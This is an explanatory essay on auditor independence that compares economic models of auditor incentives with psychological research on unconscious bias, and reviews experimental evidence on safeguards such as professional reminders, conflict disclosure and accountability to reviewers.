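In this model a manager wants every project to continue, and the shareholders hire an auditor to catch the bad ones. In an invented example, 40 per cent of projects are bad, and a bad project returns $3 million on average if it continues and $5 million if the shareholders close it. An honest auditor who catches three bad projects in four is worth 0.4 × 0.75 × $2 million, or $600,000, to the shareholders. But an auditor who earns more from this client than they could elsewhere wants to keep the client, and may hide a bad project for that reason alone.

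Acemoglu argued that the manager's threat to dismiss the auditor has to be credible. If shareholders treat a dismissal as a sign of trouble, the manager needs an innocent excuse for it. Giving the auditor extra tasks supplies one, since the manager can complain about the other work. Collusion is also more likely when audit firms face little competition, because each client is then worth more to its auditor. Bonuses are a poor remedy because they make the job more valuable and dismissal more painful, whereas the threat of legal punishment makes the job less valuable. Acemoglu concluded that a flat fee combined with the threat of legal punishment can work best, which is roughly the system the United States had.

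So an economic argument that doesn't rely on unconscious bias gives some support to the ban on consulting that Bazerman and his colleagues wanted.

### What a firm with many clients has to lose

Other economists thought the existing penalties were easily large enough. Antle, Griffin and colleagues (1997) wrote *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main association, which was then trying to persuade a new standards board to loosen the independence rules. The four economists complained that critics looked at one threat at a time, such as a consulting contract, when they should look at everything an audit firm stands to gain or lose.

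Much of what an audit firm would lose by giving up its independence comes from its other clients. An auditor with a single client depends on that client for all its audit income. A firm with thousands of clients can survive losing any one of them, but a reputation for selling its opinion could drive away the rest. In 1996 the six largest American accounting firms, the Big Six, earned about $6 billion from audits. Antle and colleagues calculated that this income, if it continued for ever, was worth $60 billion at an interest rate of 10 per cent. They treated that sum as a kind of bond that the firms would forfeit if they gave up their independence.

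The $60 billion is too high, as they partly acknowledge. It is the combined revenue of six firms before costs, and no firm could lose the others' share. A firmer figure is the $3.5 billion that partners had invested in the six firms, although this leaves out the value of their careers. The argument also depends on clients wanting an independent auditor. Before the law required audits, 94 per cent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already published audited accounts, which suggests that many companies found an outside opinion worth paying for. It is less clear whether they would pay more for a strict auditor than for a lenient one with the same name.

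Lawsuits add to what auditors stand to lose. In 1993 the Big Six spent $1.082 billion on judgments, settlements and legal defence, or 19.4 per cent of their accounting and auditing revenue. After insurance, the net cost was 11.9 per cent. In 1992 awards and settlements came to $186,000 per partner, when the average partner earned $212,000. Laventhol & Horwath, once the seventh-largest firm, went bankrupt in 1990, partly because of such costs. An auditor who had lived through those years would be unlikely to see a lawsuit as a distant penalty of the kind Loewenstein described to the SEC.

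However, large penalties deter lying only if liars pay them more often than honest auditors do. Many accountants believed that investors sued them mainly because a client had failed and the audit firm still had money. Antle and colleagues replied that many claims involved solvent clients. Insolvent clients accounted for between 34 and 60 per cent of claims in each year from 1987 to 1993. This supports their case, but it does not show how much an honest report reduces an auditor's chance of being sued.

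They also found little sign that consulting had done harm. An insurance broker had records of 610 claims against the Big Six, and claimants alleged in only three of them that consulting had impaired the auditor's independence. Insurers did not consider consulting when they set premiums. This is reasonable evidence against auditors openly trading opinions for contracts, but much weaker evidence against sincere bias. Plaintiffs' lawyers look for documents and motives that a jury will understand, and an auditor who believes the client's story would not write an incriminating memo.

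The most awkward problem for the argument is that individual partners sign audits on the firm's behalf. Antle and colleagues grant that an individual accountant may misjudge the consequences of misconduct, because one partner's misconduct damages the reputation of all the others. They expect firms to deal with this through training, second reviews and pay policies. Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Six, gave up auditing public companies in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Its fate shows that one client can ruin a firm, and that the risk of ruin did not protect Enron's investors.

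Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, looked for effects of fee dependence in local offices, where partners deal with clients and issue reports. They studied 6,747 American companies that the Big Six audited through 499 offices in the 1996 financial year. No client accounted for more than 0.2 per cent of its audit firm's business, measured by clients' sales, but the average client made up about 8 per cent of its local office's business. If dependence on fees makes auditors lenient, offices should be most lenient with the clients that make up the largest share of their business.

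Reynolds and Francis found instead that auditors were stricter with larger clients. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or running short of cash, auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive the year if it was large relative to the office's other clients. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, which are the income and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands and that managers can most easily adjust. Reynolds and Francis favour the explanation that a scandal at a large client does the auditor more damage. They point out that a lawsuit over a 10 per cent fall in the value of General Motors could cost a big audit firm more than its worldwide annual revenue.

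This is some of the best evidence for the economic view, since it suggests that auditors respond to what they could lose. But every company in the sample paid its auditor, so the comparison cannot detect leniency that auditors show to all paying clients. Reynolds and Francis say their design assumes that auditors report objectively on small clients. Francis, who held a professorship named after the audit firm KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC as evidence against one rationale for restricting consulting.

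### A condition for truthful reporting

A short formula captures most of this reasoning. An auditor has found a misstatement. Reporting it will lose the client, whose future business is worth V today after costs. If the auditor stays silent they keep the client, but with probability p they will pay a penalty L in t years' time. L includes fines, damages and any other business that the scandal drives away. If the auditor discounts the future at a rate of r per year, they report truthfully when

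p × L ÷ (1 + r)^t ≥ V

If a client is worth $1 million and the auditor faces a 5 per cent chance of paying a $30 million penalty in five years, the expected penalty is $1.5 million. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, that comes to $1.18 million, which is more than the client is worth, so the auditor reports truthfully. The same threat was not enough in the earlier example, which used a discount rate of 10 per cent. Even at 5 per cent the margin is thin, because the auditor stays honest only if they put the chance of a penalty at about 4.3 per cent or higher.

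The formula also shows why the number of clients matters. If the only penalty is the loss of other clients, each worth $1 million, the firm needs at least 26 of them before honest reporting is more profitable. A firm with nine others would expect misreporting to cost it about $350,000, so it would misreport.

The probability p includes only the extra chance of a lawsuit that comes from misreporting. If investors would sue 3 per cent of honest auditors anyway and win the same sum, only 2 of the 5 percentage points count, and the penalty is worth about $470,000. Barnes, in *Auditor independence when management attempt to mislead*, found that a rational auditor is unlikely to approve biased accounts in a model without legal costs, but likely to do so once the model includes them. Legal costs have the same effect in this formula, because investors who expect to spend more on lawyers than they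 would recover do not sue, which lowers p.

A partner's incentives can differ from the firm's. If the firm's $30 million penalty fell equally on 100 partners, each would lose $300,000, and a 5 per cent chance of that loss in five years is equivalent to losing about $12,000 today. The partner in charge of the account, who would lose a $50,000 bonus if the client left, therefore has a good reason to stay silent even though the firm would prefer the truth. If the firm would also dismiss that partner after a scandal, at a personal cost of $2 million, the partner's expected loss rises by about $78,000 in today's money, and honesty is again in the partner's financial interest. Much therefore depends on whether firms punish their own partners and whether partners expect them to.

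### Where the two sides disagree

Several of the psychologists' claims fit into this formula. One is present bias, in which some people discount everything that is not immediate by an extra, one-off amount, on top of ordinary discounting. If the auditor multiplies the future penalty by 0.7, its value falls from $1.18 million to $820,000, and the auditor misreports. This assumes that the value of keeping the client is immediate, as with a bonus or the relief of avoiding an argument. If V consisted entirely of later fees, the same factor would reduce it to $700,000, and the auditor would report honestly.

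Wishful thinking lowers the auditor's estimate of p, the chance of a penalty. An auditor who badly wants to keep the client may persuade themselves that p is 3 per cent when it is really 5. Even without present bias, the auditor then values the threat at $710,000 and again misreports.

But an economist can reply that both auditors still respond to sanctions. If a regulator doubles L to $60 million, the wishful auditor values the threat at $1.41 million and tells the truth. So does the auditor with present bias, who values it at $1.65 million. An auditor with both failings values it at $990,000, which is just too little, but a slightly larger fine would work. When a bias shrinks the threat by a fixed proportion, the regulator needs a larger penalty to keep the auditor honest, but a large enough one will do so.

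Deterring a wishful auditor takes a penalty of about $43 million, which no court can collect from a firm worth $35 million. Raising the penalty within what a firm can pay still has some deterrent effect, unless the auditor sees no misstatement at all or wishful belief grows with the stakes.

The behavioural argument is about honest auditors who see no misstatement and are sure that the accounts are right. They believe the extra chance of a penalty is zero, so they expect no extra penalty, however large the fine.

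It matters a great deal how often auditors are that certain, because sanctions can still influence an auditor who has a little doubt. An auditor who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the accounts are wrong, and who would face the $1.18 million penalty if they were, should be willing to spend up to about $23,500 on a test to settle the question. If bias has cut the doubt to 0.5 per cent, the same test is worth less than $6,000, and the auditor will skip it if it costs $10,000. Doubling the penalty raises the test's value to nearly $12,000, so the auditor runs it and finds the error, even though nobody intended to deceive. Bazerman and Loewenstein remark that threats cannot deter what people do not know they are doing. This is true of signing the report, but penalties can still affect the work that comes before it.

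It would be more damaging to the economic view if auditors' beliefs changed with the stakes. If doubling the fine also led the wishful auditor to halve their estimate of the chance of being caught, from 3 per cent to 1.5, the penalty they expect would stay at $710,000 and the larger fine would deter them no more than the original. If their estimate fell further, the larger fine would make lying more likely. Whether anyone reacts this way is an empirical question. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat later changed several of the incentives at once.

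### When reputation rewards silence

Economists usually count reputation among the forces that keep auditors honest. In McLennan and Park's *The Market for Liars*, some auditors start with a reputation for honesty and refuse bribes to keep it, because it lets them charge more. Even in this model the protection is fragile, because a reputation for honesty can lose value when more honest auditors enter the market.

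Corona and Randhawa (2010), in *The Auditor's Slippery Slope*, showed that reputation can also cause dishonesty. In their model, the same manager and auditor meet in two periods while the audit market forms a view of the auditor. Although the auditor cares only about reputation, a scheming manager can lead the firm down a slippery slope into misreporting.

For example, suppose an auditor honestly misses an overstated inventory in the first year, then finds it in the second and realizes it was there before. Reporting it now would tell the market that last year's audit was poor, which would certainly cost the firm $3 million in lost business. If the auditor says nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone else will expose the problem, at a cost of $10 million. The expected cost of silence is $2 million, so the auditor stays silent. A manager who foresees this has an incentive to get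 a small falsehood past the auditor early.

In the reporting condition, the cost of honesty now rises from V to V plus the damage from revealing the earlier mistake. If that damage is $300,000, honesty costs the auditor in the main example $1.3 million, which exceeds the threat of $1.18 million, so the auditor misreports. A more valuable reputation may not make the auditor confess, because confessing also damages it. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure in five years, the threat is worth about 3.9 per cent of L. If confessing would immediately destroy 4 per cent of L, no increase in the value of the firm's reputation can make the auditor confess.

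This economic account competes with the psychological account of escalation, in which auditors accept something worse later to defend an earlier decision. Both can begin with an innocent error and end in a cover-up, so a scandal that follows this course does not favour either. Replacing the partner within the same firm should change little if auditors stay silent to protect the firm's name, because a confession would still hurt the firm. But if they stay silent because they cannot bear to have been wrong, a new partner with no decision to defend should speak up. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies to change the lead partner but not the firm, so it would interrupt psychological escalation much better than escalation driven by the firm's reputation.

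An amnesty would also distinguish the economic explanation from motivated reasoning. Auditors who are protecting their reputations should come forward if they can correct old errors quietly and with little penalty, but those who have convinced themselves that the old figures are right would see nothing to correct.

### Self-deception that responds to incentives

Some economists, like psychologists, study how sincere people such as auditors come to hold biased beliefs. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) review theories in which people value certain beliefs and, usually without realising it, trade accuracy against comfort or usefulness. They propose treating beliefs like other goods, which people produce, invest in and consume. They discuss beliefs in general, from health to house prices, but much of their work applies readily to auditing.

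In the basic model, a person receives news in the first period and either accepts it or distorts it. In the second period, the person lives with the resulting belief and acts on it, and in the third, the truth comes out and the person suffers the consequences of any mistakes. The auditor of the warehouse company first finds maintenance records that cast doubt on the refit. An auditor who takes them seriously has an unpleasant few months and may lose the client, while one who explains them away has an easier time until investors discover the error.

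Bénabou and Tirole sort methods of self-deception into three groups. First, people avoid sources that may hold bad news. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, refuse a free, accurate and anonymous test. Second, people fail to revise their beliefs properly when bad news reaches them anyway. Third, they act in ways that they later treat as evidence about themselves, like a patient who takes on strenuous activities as proof of good health. Auditors could do all three. They might never ask for the maintenance records, or read them as describing smaller jobs, or run many easy tests and feel reassured by their own diligence.

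The theory is consistent with much of what the psychologists argue. Intelligence and education do not protect people from motivated reasoning, because people can use both to build better excuses. In experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, participants with the highest scores for numeracy and reflective thinking were less prone than others to self-serving errors on neutral questions, but more prone on charged ones such as gun control. Bénabou and Tirole add that people who know they tend to deceive themselves still end up with inflated beliefs, because they cannot fully reconstruct what they have ignored. If experienced auditors are like this, their skill does not guarantee unbiased judgment.

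They also suggest that anger can help distinguish a protected belief from an ordinary mistake. Someone who is merely careless or confused should welcome more information, while someone defending a belief they value tends to get angry. A partner who loses their temper when a junior colleague asks for the maintenance records fits the theory, although the anger could have another cause, such as a close deadline.

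This theory also partly supports the economists, because it predicts that people deceive themselves less when a mistake would do them more harm, even if they never consciously weigh the consequences. Consistent with this, Hutmacher and colleagues found that rewards for accuracy somewhat reduce biased evaluation. Larger fines could therefore reduce bias even in auditors who do not know they are biased. Bias may well be both unconscious and responsive to incentives, though the two sides have mostly argued as if it had to be one or the other.

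However, the same theory also suggests why higher stakes might make beliefs less realistic. It assumes that people feel dread while they wait for the outcome, and a larger penalty gives them more to dread. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the auditor can still escape the penalty. An auditor who has signed nothing can avoid the fine altogether by facing the records and refusing to approve the accounts, so a larger fine encourages realism. But an auditor who approved the same treatment last year may already be liable. For that auditor, facing the records means months of fear about a penalty they can no longer fully avoid, so a larger fine makes it more tempting not to look. If this is right, regulators should combine heavy penalties for new misstatements with leniency for auditors who promptly correct their old ones.

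## The case that professional norms and safeguards can contain the bias

A third position accepts much of the psychology but not the conclusion that Bazerman and his colleagues drew from it. Its supporters agree that payment and familiarity can bias an auditor's sincere judgement, and that fines may do little about a bias the auditor is unaware of. But auditors also belong to teams, firms and a profession, which can push them towards scepticism while the client pushes them towards agreement. If these pressures roughly cancel out, regulators can work on strengthening the professional pressure and let clients keep paying for audits.

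On this view, colleagues, reminders and procedures can contain auditors' bias without curing it, as long as they bring the final opinion back in line with the evidence. That is still difficult, because a safeguard that makes auditors tougher on every client will catch more false accounts but also produce more unfair objections to sound ones.

### King's trust game

In *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (2000), Ronald King, an accounting researcher at Washington University in St Louis, tested whether one psychological pressure could cancel another. He paired business students, one as manager and one as auditor. The manager held an investor's money and took about 48, 70 or 88 per cent of it, while the auditor guessed which amount the manager would take. An auditor who expected the smallest theft ran a cheap audit with a 29 per cent chance of catching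 the manager, and one who expected the largest ran a costlier audit with a 53 per cent chance. If the audit caught nothing, the auditor might have to pay damages, which grew with the amount stolen.

Auditors always did best by guessing correctly. Both players did well if the manager took the smallest amount and the auditor expected it. But if the auditor expected the smallest amount, the manager could earn even more by taking the largest, and the auditor then lost money on average. In theory, two players who understood this and cared only about money would both choose the middle option.

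King ran the game in four settings, with 11 pairs in each. In the baseline setting, the players had no contact beyond the game. In the second, managers could make non-binding promises. Each pair first played five "Get Acquainted" rounds, and the auditor then saw what the manager had done. These rounds paid a fixed 50 cents each whatever the players chose, so managers could look honest at no cost. They could then send a message before each later round promising to take the smallest amount.

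The third setting had no promises but made the auditors into a group. They introduced themselves, wore name tags, chose a team name and worked on a quiz together. King also told them that the group would learn who had incurred the highest damages. The fourth setting combined the promises with the group. In every setting, the pairs then played 18 or 19 rounds for money, and auditors did not find out how much their managers had taken until the rounds ended.

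| Setting | Auditor expected the smallest theft | Manager took the smallest amount | Manager took the largest amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42% | 24% | 46% |
| Promises | 68% | 24% | 62% |
| Group | 31% | 41% | 34% |
| Promises and group | 48% | 25% | 51% |

Managers broke most of their promises. In the setting with promises but no group, they made a promise in 192 of 203 rounds but took the smallest amount in only 49, so they broke at least 143 promises. Auditors who received a promise still trusted managers 72 per cent of the time. That fell to 51 per cent among auditors who belonged to a group.

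King measured self-serving bias as the increase in trust over the baseline. Promises alone raised trust by 26 percentage points, but with the group the increase was 6 points and not statistically significant. In the version published in The Accounting Review, King (2002) concluded that the group had neutralised the bias, and that this called into question the claim by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein that auditors cannot be impartial.

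### How much King's game can show

The experiment is good evidence that a psychological bias can be counteracted without removing its cause. King changed only the auditors' relations with one another, leaving the managers' incentives and promises alone, and the auditors became much less gullible.

But neutralising the bias only returned auditors to a baseline that was already too trusting. In the setting with both promises and a group, they expected the smallest theft about twice as often as it happened. With the group alone, they were too suspicious, trusting managers in 31 per cent of rounds although managers took the smallest amount in 41 per cent. The group seems to have made auditors more suspicious in general without helping them tell honest managers from dishonest ones.

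A larger problem is that King's auditors earned a flat fee and could not lose the client, so they had no financial reason to please the manager. Trusting the manager cost them money. Given how often managers took each amount in the setting with promises alone, an auditor who always expected the smallest theft would have earned about 4.3 units a round, compared with 6.3 for one who always expected the middle amount. Trust did make the audit cheaper, and it paid well if the manager turned out to be honest. Even so, these auditors look more like people who were deceived than professionals who profit from what they believe.

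The group was also unusually helpful because its members shared an interest in keeping damages low and had no reason to please any manager. Colleagues in an audit firm want to avoid damages too, but they also want the fee. At Arthur Andersen, senior people overruled the internal group that had objected to Enron's accounting. An economist could add that naming the worst performer in front of colleagues is a penalty, so the result partly supports the view that penalties work, even when they come late.

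King's main tests overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat the roughly 200 choices in each setting as separate observations, although only 11 auditors made them. A naturally trusting auditor could contribute 18 or 19 trusting choices. King reports that counting each subject once gives the same pattern, but with lower statistical significance. Some of the students who played managers may have taken part in more than one session. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is quite uncertain.

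Prompt feedback may be another safeguard against unwarranted trust. In King's last six rounds, auditors now knew what their managers had done, and their trust fell from 68 to 47 per cent in the setting with promises alone. Real auditors, however, often wait years to learn that a client deceived them, and they may never find out.

### Changing the client

Mark Nelson, an accounting researcher at Cornell, replied to Moore and colleagues in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing* (2006). He argued that they had focused too much on the auditor and had not sufficiently considered how recent reforms also changed clients' incentives and actions. An audit fails only if the accounts are wrong and the auditor lets them through, so a reform that leads clients to prepare more accurate accounts can prevent failures without making auditors less biased.

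Suppose that 10 of every 100 companies try to inflate their profits and auditors miss four of the ten. If a reform deters half of those companies but auditors are no better at catching the rest, two sets of false accounts get through instead of four. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act contained measures of this kind, such as requiring chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts personally.

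The Act also put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, which helps only if the committee wants a strict auditor. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) asked audit committee members to choose between hypothetical auditors with different strengths. The choices showed that members cared most about accuracy, closely followed by how well the auditor communicated. They cared less about experience, quality controls and the auditor's record with regulators. Interviews with committee members supported this ranking.

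This gives some support to Nelson's argument, because an auditor who wants to please such a committee has a reason to be accurate. But directors choosing between real firms cannot observe accuracy directly, and they can judge communication much more easily. A firm that is pleasant to deal with may therefore do better in practice than these choices suggest.

King's results show that auditors and clients influence each other. When the group made auditors more suspicious, managers took the largest amount less often, in 34 per cent of rounds instead of 46. When promises made auditors more trusting, managers took it more often. So a reform aimed at clients may lose some of its effect if clients learn that their auditors are easily persuaded, and any estimate of the harm from auditor bias should include the misstatements it encourages.

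Nelson also wanted researchers to look for unintended effects before anyone enacted further reforms. Bazerman and colleagues complained that the auditing industry had exploited such arguments to defend a system that benefits auditors financially. It is fair to warn that auditors gain from delay, but that does not answer the point about clients. Waiting for evidence is more reasonable if a reform is hard to reverse or if someone is collecting the evidence.

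### Reminding auditors of their profession

King gave auditors a group they could see. Real auditors often work at the client's offices, where they may think less about their profession than about the client's staff nearby. Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, tested whether reminding auditors of their profession would help. Identity here means how far people see themselves as sharing a group's values, and salience means how much they are thinking about that group at the time.

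Bauer ran two experiments in which the auditors had no history with the client. Those who identified more strongly with the client, because they shared its values, agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment. When Bauer used a reminder to heighten the auditors' sense of professional identity, this effect disappeared and they became more sceptical.

The client in these experiments was a stranger, so auditors can start to take a client's side without years of familiarity. Bauer suggested reminders as a cheaper alternative to rotation, which may have side effects. In a study described by the Gies College of Business (2015), the benefit of a sceptical mindset disappeared and even reversed when auditors rotated.

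An earlier version of the research, Bauer's (2011) doctoral thesis *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, was less encouraging. In experiments with experienced auditors, Bauer also measured how strongly each one identified with the profession. Those who identified more strongly did not agree with the client any less, even after a reminder of their professional role. Recruiting committed people and training them well may therefore not be enough, if what matters is whether auditors are thinking about that role when they make the decision.

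The thesis also included a task with a clear answer, but the results were inconclusive about whether identifying with the client mattered. This offers only weak support for the idea that motivated reasoning needs ambiguity.

Pressure from a client may sometimes remind auditors of their duty to be independent. Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma* describes research by Koch and Salterio in which auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's accounts when they felt a greater affinity for the client or when it pressured them explicitly. But when auditors felt that the pressure was too intense and threatened their image of themselves as independent professionals, they pushed back, so intense pressure may be less dangerous than affinity.

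Audit firms can make the bias worse by asking staff to keep clients satisfied. Ricci, in *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors' Willingness to Challenge*, found that auditors who had performed well on client service were less willing to challenge management's accounting if they saw that performance as a sign of commitment to service. The effect disappeared when Ricci presented the performance as progress towards a service goal. Ricci had expected the progress framing to make good performers more willing than the others to challenge management, since people who have made progress on one goal often turn to another, but it did not.

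Reminders do not always work as intended. Hickey, in *The Effects of Future Identity and Utility Value*, expected auditors to value their work more when they thought of themselves as future auditors and considered how useful the task would be in an audit career. Instead, auditors in that condition valued the work less and thought about it less thoroughly than those in any other condition. Career reminders may be a poor choice because an auditor's career depends partly on keeping clients.

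The results on reminders are promising but may not hold up in real audits. Reminders cost little and have changed the judgements of practising auditors, whereas teaching participants about self-serving bias in the lawsuit experiments did not change theirs. But in an experiment a reminder has to influence only one judgement, and an audit takes weeks or months. Auditors might soon ignore a message they saw every morning.

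### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure is the safeguard regulators turn to most readily. Since 2008, US auditors have had to tell a potential client's audit committee about any conflicts of interest before it hires them, and to affirm their independence in writing at least once a year (*Auditors Must Reveal Conflicts of Interest*, Treasury & Risk, 2008). The idea is that people who know about a conflict can allow for it.

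Cain's *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a dissertation supervised by Moore and Loewenstein, set out the conditions under which disclosing a conflict of interest works. Readers must be able to estimate how much the conflict has influenced the adviser and correct for it. They must also correct for any harm the disclosure itself causes. Cain argued that these conditions are often not met. Most people picture a conflict as a temptation to lie, so they underestimate how much it can distort honest advice. They also tend to trust their own adviser, even when they accept that advisers in general are biased.

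People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. In one study that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The phone numbers strongly influenced their guesses.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest with jars of coins. One participant estimated how much money a jar held and earned more for being accurate. A second, who had better information about the jar, gave advice and earned more if the estimate was high. Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about this conflict. Estimators who knew allowed for the bias, but not by enough, and were worse off than those who didn't know.

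For example, suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $22, and the estimator takes off $1 out of ordinary caution and says $21. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $27, and the estimator, made more sceptical by the warning, takes off $4 and says $23. The estimate is then $3 too high instead of $1.

Cain and colleagues gave two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Some advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Others may feel that disclosure morally licenses them to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. The second explanation is more relevant to honest auditors, because an auditor who sincerely believes the accounts has nothing to exaggerate on purpose. Honest auditors might stop guarding against their own leanings once the conflict is disclosed.

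Auditors seem to show a similar effect after being strict. Bauer, Bucaro and Estep (2020) found that auditors accepted more aggressive accounting from a client after reporting a serious weakness in its internal controls than after reporting none. Being strict once apparently made them feel entitled to be lenient. Prompting auditors with the goal of audit quality reduced the effect, which is further evidence in favour of reminders.

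The 2005 result has held up reasonably well for advisers but less well for the people they advise. In a direct replication of a later version, in which advisers recommended the sale price of houses, Sah again found that disclosure made advice more biased. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed how accurate the advised people were or how much they discounted the advice. But when Sah pooled the data with data from the study it replicated, the people being advised earned less money with disclosure than without it.

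Other experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends heavily on the setting. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, found that disclosure backfired in the same way, but the effect faded or even reversed as players gained experience and had reputations to protect. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, pointed out that the listeners in the 2005 study had little choice but to use the advice and could not punish an adviser who misled them.

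In Church and Kuang's experiment, investors could decline to invest, in which case the adviser earned nothing extra. In some sessions, they could also pay to penalise the adviser for bad advice. Disclosure alone neither increased the advisers' bias nor reduced it enough, but disclosure combined with the threat of a penalty reduced it markedly, and investors made more accurate predictions. Advisers apparently expected investors to pay for the penalty even though it brought them no money back. Disclosure can therefore make sanctions more effective, because people learn whose advice to scrutinise.

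Cain and Banker (2020) replied that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. This objection is important because the adviser in Church and Kuang's experiment had private information about the true value, and could presumably tell how far the advice departed from it. Such an adviser can stop exaggerating to avoid a penalty, but an auditor who has persuaded themselves of the client's view does not know they are exaggerating.

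Research on working professionals is mixed. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argued that disclosing a conflict of interest makes people think about what others expect of them. Laypeople playing financial advisers, who thought selfish advice was normal in that role, became more biased after disclosure, while those playing medical advisers became less biased. Real financial and medical advisers also typically became less biased, because their professional norms emphasise putting clients first.

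However, Jamal, Marshall and Tan (2016), in *Does Disclosure of Conflict of Interest Increase or Decrease Bias?*, studied experienced professional valuers, whose work is closer to auditing. When the conflict favoured the current client, disclosing it increased bias towards that client.

The two results may be compatible. A doctor's client is the patient who relies on the advice, so a doctor who remembers to put clients first will give better advice. But an auditor's client is the company that wants a clean opinion, while investors rely on that opinion. If disclosure reminds auditors to put their clients first, it could make their opinions worse. Auditors instead need to remember their duty to the readers of the accounts.

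Disclosure can also work by discouraging people from taking on conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein (2013), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it if they could. An audit firm could respond by refusing consulting work from companies it audits, but it cannot avoid the audit fee, the conflict that Bazerman and his colleagues cared about most.

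Outside the laboratory, disclosure has had uneven effects in medicine. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research finding that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A later federal law had little effect on the average payment from drug companies to doctors, and the companies made larger payments to fewer doctors.

Disclosure can also harm honest advisers. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (2020), Sah and Feiler report six experiments with 1,766 people on advisers who gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. They call the resulting damage to the relationship a disclosure penalty. In *The paradox of disclosure* (2023), Sah describes a "burden of disclosure" effect, in which people trust an adviser less after a disclosure but comply more because of social pressure.

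The main problem with disclosing an auditor's fee is that it adds little, since investors already know that companies pay their auditors. Investors also cannot adjust a clean opinion as someone can take $4 off an estimate, because the auditor usually gives a verdict rather than a number. At most, they can trust all clean opinions somewhat less, which is unfair to companies whose accounts are sound.

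### Answering to someone whose views are unknown

Auditors could also be required to justify their judgements to someone who wants accuracy and whose opinion they cannot guess. Moore and colleagues thought accountability works best this way because auditors have no known opinion to drift towards. In the warehouse example, an auditor defending a conclusion to an unfamiliar reviewer would be wise to read both the engineer's letter and the maintenance records.

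In the experiment by Wilks, auditors leaned towards the partner's opinion if they heard it before they evaluated the evidence. This suggests that partners should keep quiet until junior staff have reached a view, which adds nothing to the cost of an audit. But junior staff can still usually tell the client's opinion from the draft accounts, and they can guess what a partner with a bonus at stake would like to hear.

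Kunda's review left open whether accountability works on people who also want a particular answer. Yuepin Zhou tested this on auditors in a dissertation at Emory University, *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*. Zhou gave auditors incentives that favoured one conclusion and held some of them accountable according to auditing standards. Zhou found no evidence that this accountability reduced the incentives' influence on how auditors evaluated information or what information they looked for. A focus on what auditors find worthwhile in the work itself looked more promising.

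This result seriously weakens the argument that existing accountability will contain the bias. It also makes sense if motivated reasoning works as Kunda describes. When the standards allow more than one answer, an auditor who wants to please the client can build a case that meets them, and accountability may only make that case better. Zhou predicted that accountability would at least widen the search for information, but it did not.

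The result does not rule out a better form of review, in which the reviewer judges how the auditor did the work, gives no hint of the preferred answer, and has no share in the fee. A decisive test would give all the auditors the same reason to favour the client and vary only what they knew about the reviewer's opinion.

Auditors could also hold themselves accountable. UNSW BusinessThink's *Understanding auditor behaviour* reports on a talk by Kathryn Kadous, an accounting professor at Emory who supervised Zhou's dissertation. Kadous said that auditors tend to think critically only when something prompts them, and recommended making the purpose of a task clear and reminding auditors why they value their profession. Fatigue, tight budgets and constant switching between tasks make critical thinking harder, so giving auditors more time may also be a safeguard.

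### Comparing the alternatives

Auditors usually judge whether the client's accounting treatment is acceptable. A stricter procedure would also require them to assess the quality of the alternatives and decide which treatment describes the company best. After finding that the engineer's letter supports spreading the cost, the warehouse company's auditor would also have to consider charging the whole $10 million this year and explain why that would be better or worse.

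This directs attention to the answer the client does not want, which seems like an improvement. But it also asks for more reasoning, and people who want a particular conclusion can use extra reasoning to reach it. An auditor might list both treatments, find three weaknesses in the one the client dislikes, and end up believing that the client's choice is the best available, when before it had seemed only tolerable.

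Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003), in *The Effect of Quality Assessment and Directional Goal Commitment*, studied this safeguard together with directional goal commitment, which is how strongly an auditor is set on reaching a particular conclusion. The two factors belong together because the same procedure could help an open-minded auditor but impair the judgment of one who already hopes to approve the client's method. A draft from 2000 raised this danger in its title, "Can accuracy goals reduce auditor objectivity?"

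Hickey's experiment shows how effort can be wasted in this way. Hickey led some auditors to think about careers outside auditing and about how useful the task would be more broadly. These auditors thought about the task more thoroughly than others did, but they used the extra thought to support the client's claims, and they performed worse than auditors who used theirs to challenge those claims. A firm that measures how much its auditors write about a difficult judgement could therefore reward the wrong auditors.

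Whether a comparison helps probably depends on the details of the instruction. In the experiments that Kunda described, a general appeal to be objective failed, but a question about reversed results worked. An auditor could be asked whether this engineer's letter would be convincing if the client wanted to charge the cost at once. Auditors would also find it harder to dismiss the alternative with a few token objections if they had to make the strongest case against the client's treatment and a colleague marked it.

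### When auditors notice but do not press

All these safeguards aim to improve how auditors think, which protects investors only if auditors also act differently. The University of Florida (2025) reported a study in which auditors, especially younger ones, noticed when clients were uncooperative but did not press them harder. Because they had already seen the warning sign, a reminder to be sceptical would have told them little new.

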